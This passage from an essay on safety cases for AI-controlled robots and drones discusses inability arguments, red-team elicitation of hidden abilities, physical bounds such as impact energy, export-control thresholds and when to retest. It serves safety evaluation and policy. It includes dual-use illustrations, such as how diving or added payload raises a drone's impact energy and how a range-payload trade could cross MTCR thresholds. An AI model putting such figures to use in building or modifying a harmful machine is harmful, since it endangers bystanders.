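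If a policy fails 100 independent trials in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 3%. But that bound doesn't apply to the next policy. For example, GPT-5.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time at controlling a simulated robot arm directly, but GPT-6 Astra did far better through the same interface.

Clymer and colleagues consider training on human demonstrations the best available check for hidden abilities. On robots, a failure after such training is weaker evidence of a missing ability than it sounds. ALOHA's operators could unwrap sweets, but a policy trained on their recordings failed in all ten attempts. Clymer and colleagues list several reasons such training may fail, and the earlier cases match some of them. A system may succeed by a different method from a person's, as the gripper did when it pushed the box with its upper finger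 instead of scooping it up. The training may also go wrong, as it did for the simulated grippers that had to start with the hardest objects.

Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the simplest route to each harm, because a system that fails at it is unlikely to manage anything more demanding. This requires care with robots, because how easy a task is for a person is a poor guide to how easy it is for a robot. GPT-6.2 Astra made a simulated humanoid add numbers perfectly on an abacus, but never got it to put a shirt in a washing machine.

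### The impact energy of a small drone

Arguments that an AI model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities will probably weaken as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate these inability arguments as potentially strong today but weak for very capable systems, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and later ones mainly on other arguments.

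A physical bound on a machine doesn't weaken in this way, since no improvement in AI gives a toy more mass or a larger battery. It supports an inability argument if the harm requires a certain amount of some physical quantity and the machine can't supply that much under any policy. (This condition is an inference from the cases above, not a rule from the safety-case literature.)

Take a drone that weighs 250 g and flies at 20 m/s. Its kinetic energy is

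½mv² = ½ × 0.25 × 20² = 50 J

If it hits a person who is standing still, the impact can't deliver more energy than that, whatever policy controls it. The *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), gives a figure for comparison. A drone in class C1, one of its classes for light drones, must either weigh less than 900 g or transmit less than 80 J to a person's head in an impact at terminal velocity, the steady speed that a falling object reaches.

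The bound is only as good as the mass and speed that go into it. Class C0, the lightest, requires a mass under 250 g and a maximum speed of 19 m/s, but that speed is for level flight, and a drone may go faster in a dive. Its terminal velocity is

v = √(2mg / ρC_dA)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of the air, A is the drone's frontal area and C_d is its drag coefficient, which depends on its shape. If C_dA is 0.01 m² (an illustrative value), a 250 g drone falls at about 20 m/s. Suppose its propellers can produce a thrust of twice its weight and a policy flies it downwards, upside down, at full power. The downward force is then three times its weight, so the energy at top speed triples to 150 J. That overstates the danger somewhat, because propellers lose thrust as the drone speeds up, but it shows how a speed on a data sheet can conceal an assumption about the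 policy.

Adding a load also raises the energy. The same drone could just about hover with another 250 g, which would double its kinetic energy at any given speed. If a cyclist riding at 10 m/s meets the original drone head-on at 20 m/s, the collision energy is about 113 J instead of 50 J. An evaluator should therefore calculate the bound from the greatest mass and speed that the motors and the air allow, and from how fast people nearby may be moving.

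Once the evaluator has done this, the bound holds for every future policy, but only for injuries from the force of the impact. Other harms from the same drone depend on different things:

| Harm | What limits it | Do low mass and speed rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from the force of a collision | Kinetic energy | Yes, if the energy is low enough |
| Cuts | Propellers and sharp edges | No, and the EU rules cover these separately |
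| Fire | The battery | No |
| A road accident caused by a startled driver | How the driver reacts | No |
| Following or filming someone | Camera, battery life and software | No |

Surveillance shows most clearly why the bound has to be on the harm itself. A drone's camera limits the detail it can capture from a given distance, but the policy controls how close the drone flies. Suppose the image is 4,000 pixels wide and covers an angle of 80 degrees. At 30 m, the image spans about 50 m, so a face 16 cm wide covers only 13 pixels, which is very little to recognise anyone by. At 5 m, the same face covers 76 pixels.

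A drone's small size may even help someone who wants to spy, since it makes the drone harder to notice. Class C1 drones must broadcast an identification number and their position, but the requirements for class C0 include no such broadcast. In both classes, a drone with a built-in "follow-me" mode must stay within 50 m of the pilot while using it. A person who writes separate software to follow somebody else is not using that mode, and Andon Labs found that AI models can write much of this software.

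### Rules that sort machines by specification

Governments and standards bodies often have to regulate a machine before they know what software it will run, so they base many of their rules on its specifications. Some of these specifications are close to physical bounds on the harm the rules are meant to prevent, while others resemble component claims.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), formed in 1987, is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category includes drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* set a "strong presumption to deny" exports in this category.

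The definition of range in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) is a good example of how to write a hardware threshold. Range is the greatest one-way distance the drone's design allows with full fuel, in still air and on the most fuel-efficient flight profile, regardless of operating restrictions or the reach of the radio link. In effect, the definition takes a maximum over policies, much as C(B, E) does. An exporter therefore can't avoid the threshold by fitting a short-range radio, which is sensible because an autonomous drone may not need a radio at all.

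The annex also tells governments to consider how range and payload trade off. Suppose a drone carries 400 kg of payload and 300 kg of fuel, and flies 2 km on each kilogram of fuel. Its range is 600 km, but its payload is below the threshold. If someone replaces 100 kg of fuel with payload, the drone carries 500 kg for 400 km and reaches both thresholds. A specification that gave only the standard load would not show that the drone can do this.

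These numbers work for judging whether a machine can deliver a heavy weapon over a long distance. They are of little use for judging other harms, and the regime doesn't rely on them alone. The guidelines apply the same presumption to any missile that a government judges to be intended for weapons of mass destruction, whether or not the annex lists it. Drones that can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol have a separate entry with no minimum range.

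Governments can change how they treat machines above the thresholds without changing the thresholds themselves. Since January 2021, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has judged applications to export the heaviest drones case by case if the drones fly slower than 800 km/h, according to its *UAV policy FAQs*. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department went further in September 2025, saying it would review drone exports much as it reviews those of crewed fighter aircraft. The European Union's control list still follows the 2024 annex, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

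Rules for smaller drones have depended on how long they can fly. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) covers drones designed to fly beyond the operator's sight if they can stay up for an hour, or for 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly stably in gusts of 25 knots (46 km/h). The United States used the same test until August 2026.

Physics limits a drone's endurance fairly tightly, as the hovering calculation showed. Wind tolerance depends much more on the control policy, because better control can keep the same airframe stable in stronger gusts. A software update might therefore move a drone past a wind-tolerance threshold with no change to its hardware. Many harms also don't require long endurance, since a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 22 km in 25 minutes.

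The US government relaxed its controls in two steps. In January 2026 it kept the test but let companies export drones that fly for less than an hour to more countries without a licence. It explained in the Federal Register (2026) that consumers could now cheaply buy capabilities that had once given armies an advantage, and that the controls had not kept up. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) dropped the wind tolerance criterion and raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the agency had found that several long-standing criteria no longer matched the market.

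That sixfold rise reflects a judgement about what is already on sale, since a drone with a given endurance can do as much harm after the change as before. According to another law firm, WSGR, the agency still applies national security controls to short-endurance drones that carry certain cameras, lasers, radars or motion sensors. Other short-endurance drones now face checks on military buyers and uses that did not previously apply to some of them.

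The UK list also contains something close to a component claim. It covers computer-operated underwater robots that are controlled using sensors for force, touch or distance to an object, or that are strong and contain titanium or composite materials. The first criterion treats certain sensors as a sign of a more capable robot. But a policy can sometimes judge contact from ordinary camera images, so a robot without the listed sensors might do some of the same work. One of the list's criteria for uncrewed submersibles is whether the designer meant the vehicle to choose its own course without live human help, which concerns the policy more than the hardware.

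Standards for robots that work beside people limit the force of contact, with different limits for different parts of the body. A simple model treats the body as a spring of stiffness k. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass m and hits the body at speed v, the peak force is

F = v√(mk)

For an effective mass of 5 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre (illustrative figures), the peak contact force is about 88 newtons at 0.25 m/s and 354 newtons at 1 m/s. An arm that is gentle at low speed can therefore injure someone at a higher speed. If its motors can't reach the higher speed, the limit supports an inability argument. If software keeps the arm slow, the limit is a form of what Clymer and colleagues call control, and the evaluator also has to show that nobody can easily remove it. Neither limit helps much if the robot is holding a knife, because a blade concentrates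 the same force on a very small area.

### What an evaluator can do

Few of these rules deal with a general-purpose AI model that can control many kinds of robot. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that policies for industrial robots and self-driving cars do not cover the full range of risks from AI systems with bodies, including deliberate physical harm and mass surveillance. They recommend mandatory testing and certification. The safety-case papers offer a method for such tests, but their main examples are computer attacks, biological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves. Much of what follows is therefore inferred from the robot cases.

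An evaluator should start by stating the harm in physical terms, and Goemans and colleagues' format of actor, harm and target helps with this. "The drone could be misused for surveillance" is too vague to test, but "A person with no robotics training uses this drone to follow a stranger through an office for ten minutes" implies a flight time, a doorway width and a distance from which the camera must recognise someone. The evaluator can compare some of these with the specification and has to test the others.

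The next step is to separate the physical bounds from the other claims in the argument. Goemans and colleagues recommend breaking a broad claim into narrower ones, each with its own evidence. For a robot, the evaluator can label each narrower claim as a physical bound, a component claim, a track-record claim or a cost claim, since these fail for different reasons. A single weak claim can be enough to undermine the argument, so it helps to find out early which claims matter most.

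When physics doesn't settle a claim, the evaluator should start with the teleoperation test, using skilled operators who have had time to practise. If the operators succeed, the inability argument no longer holds for that machine, however poorly current AI models score. If they fail, the evaluator should still try the best available controllers. Clymer and colleagues say the red team should be about as capable as real attackers. For a commercial robot, that means giving the model being tested the walking or grasping policies that the robot's users would have, instead of making it command every motor.

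Surroundings and parts need the same treatment. Clymer and colleagues warn that red teams will probably miss the best *scaffolding*, the supporting software that users build around a model. Cheap hardware can play the same role. Let N(B, k) be all the machines that someone could make from the machine B by spending at most k on parts. What matters for misuse is then

max over B′ in N(B, k) of C(B′, E)

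for whichever surroundings E the attacker can choose. Nobody can calculate this exactly, but an evaluator can try the obvious additions, such as a depth camera or a larger battery. In the earlier tests, a nearby wall and a pointing tool each made a large difference, which a test with one kit in one room would have missed.

How far the system is from the danger also matters. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a *margin of safety* by testing easier versions of the task and its component steps, as Drone-Bench does when it scores each stage of a flight separately. For a physical bound, the margin is a ratio. A drone with 50 J of impact energy is below an 80 J limit by a factor of 1.6, but energy grows with the square of speed, so flying 26% faster would bring it to the limit.

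If a claim depends on what policies can do so far, an evaluator can use the margin to estimate when to test again. Suppose the best policy succeeds 5% of the time (odds of 1 to 19) and the evaluator would be worried by 50% (even odds). If the odds double every five months, they will reach that level in about 21 months, and if they double every five weeks, in about five months. Both rates are assumptions, and progress may come in jumps, so the evaluator should retest well before the calculated date.

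Events such as the arrival of a much better AI model, a sharp fall in the price of a relevant part, or an incident elsewhere should also trigger a retest. Clymer and colleagues tie each safety case to a *deployment window*, a fixed period after which the developer needs a new assessment, and recommend that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case. Goemans and colleagues want developers to watch for new kinds of attack and to have a procedure for revising the case when one appears. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the safety case in other industries as a document that engineers maintain until they decommission the system.

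A manufacturer may be unable to act on what a retest finds. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively withdraw an AI model after releasing it openly, so its safety case needs more foresight. Much the same applies to a robot that a customer can keep offline and load with new software. Before selling one, a manufacturer would need to consider the control policies that people may have for it several years later.

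Finally, someone other than the developer should argue that the system is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a *risk case* describing how the system could cause harm, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. They cite an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry's author wanted safety cases to become risk cases so that people would focus on what could go wrong. For robots, the outside team could include people who train control policies professionally, since they are the most likely to notice that an apparent hardware limit is really a limit of one controller.

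### Objections

Evaluations are still useful even though failing at a harmful task never proves that a robot is incapable of it, and any limit short of a law of physics may be overcome. A safety case does not need proof. Clymer and colleagues define it as an argument that the chance of a catastrophe during the deployment window is below an acceptable threshold, and give 0.1% as an example. Evidence that no available policy comes close to completing a harmful task can support a claim about the next six months, though it would not support one about the next ten years.

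The same developer could reasonably worry about false alarms. Most limits that people never write about may well hold, and the published cases, as already discussed, exaggerate how often limits fall. An evaluator who treated every unproven limit as a danger would delay a great many harmless machines, and people might stop listening. One reply is to let the stakes decide how much testing to do. Let p be the chance that a limit has fallen since the last test, H the cost of the harm that a new test would prevent if it had, and c the cost of the test. Testing again is worthwhile if

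pH > c

If p is 2% and a test costs $50,000, the harm has to exceed $2.5 million for the test to be worth its cost. A robot vacuum cleaner would rarely meet that threshold, but a drone that might injure a crowd could. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend lower acceptable probabilities for more severe outcomes, as in aviation.

Others object that an analysis of the best possible policy leaves out obstacles that real attackers face. Attackers have to obtain materials, build or modify a machine, and make it work reliably without a laboratory's support staff. Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing to remain an important constraint on weapons, and Tesla's and Figure's trouble with their robots' hands suggests that dependable hardware is hard to make, even for a well-funded company.

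This is a strong objection for anything an attacker would have to build. It belongs in the description of the actor, and an evaluator can test it by giving people with realistic skills and a realistic budget the same job. It is much weaker for machines that anyone can buy, because the manufacturer has already solved the production problems. The US government relaxed its drone rules because such machines had become cheap and common. Reliability also matters much less when a single success is enough to cause harm.

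If buyers can get equally capable drones elsewhere, restricting one product may prevent very little harm, even if the evaluation was right about what it can do. Evaluators should therefore report separately what the machine could do and how much it adds to what people can already get. If it adds little, that may be a good reason to allow the sale. People protecting offices, crowds or power stations still need to know what the machine could do, because a harmful capability is no less dangerous when more people have it.
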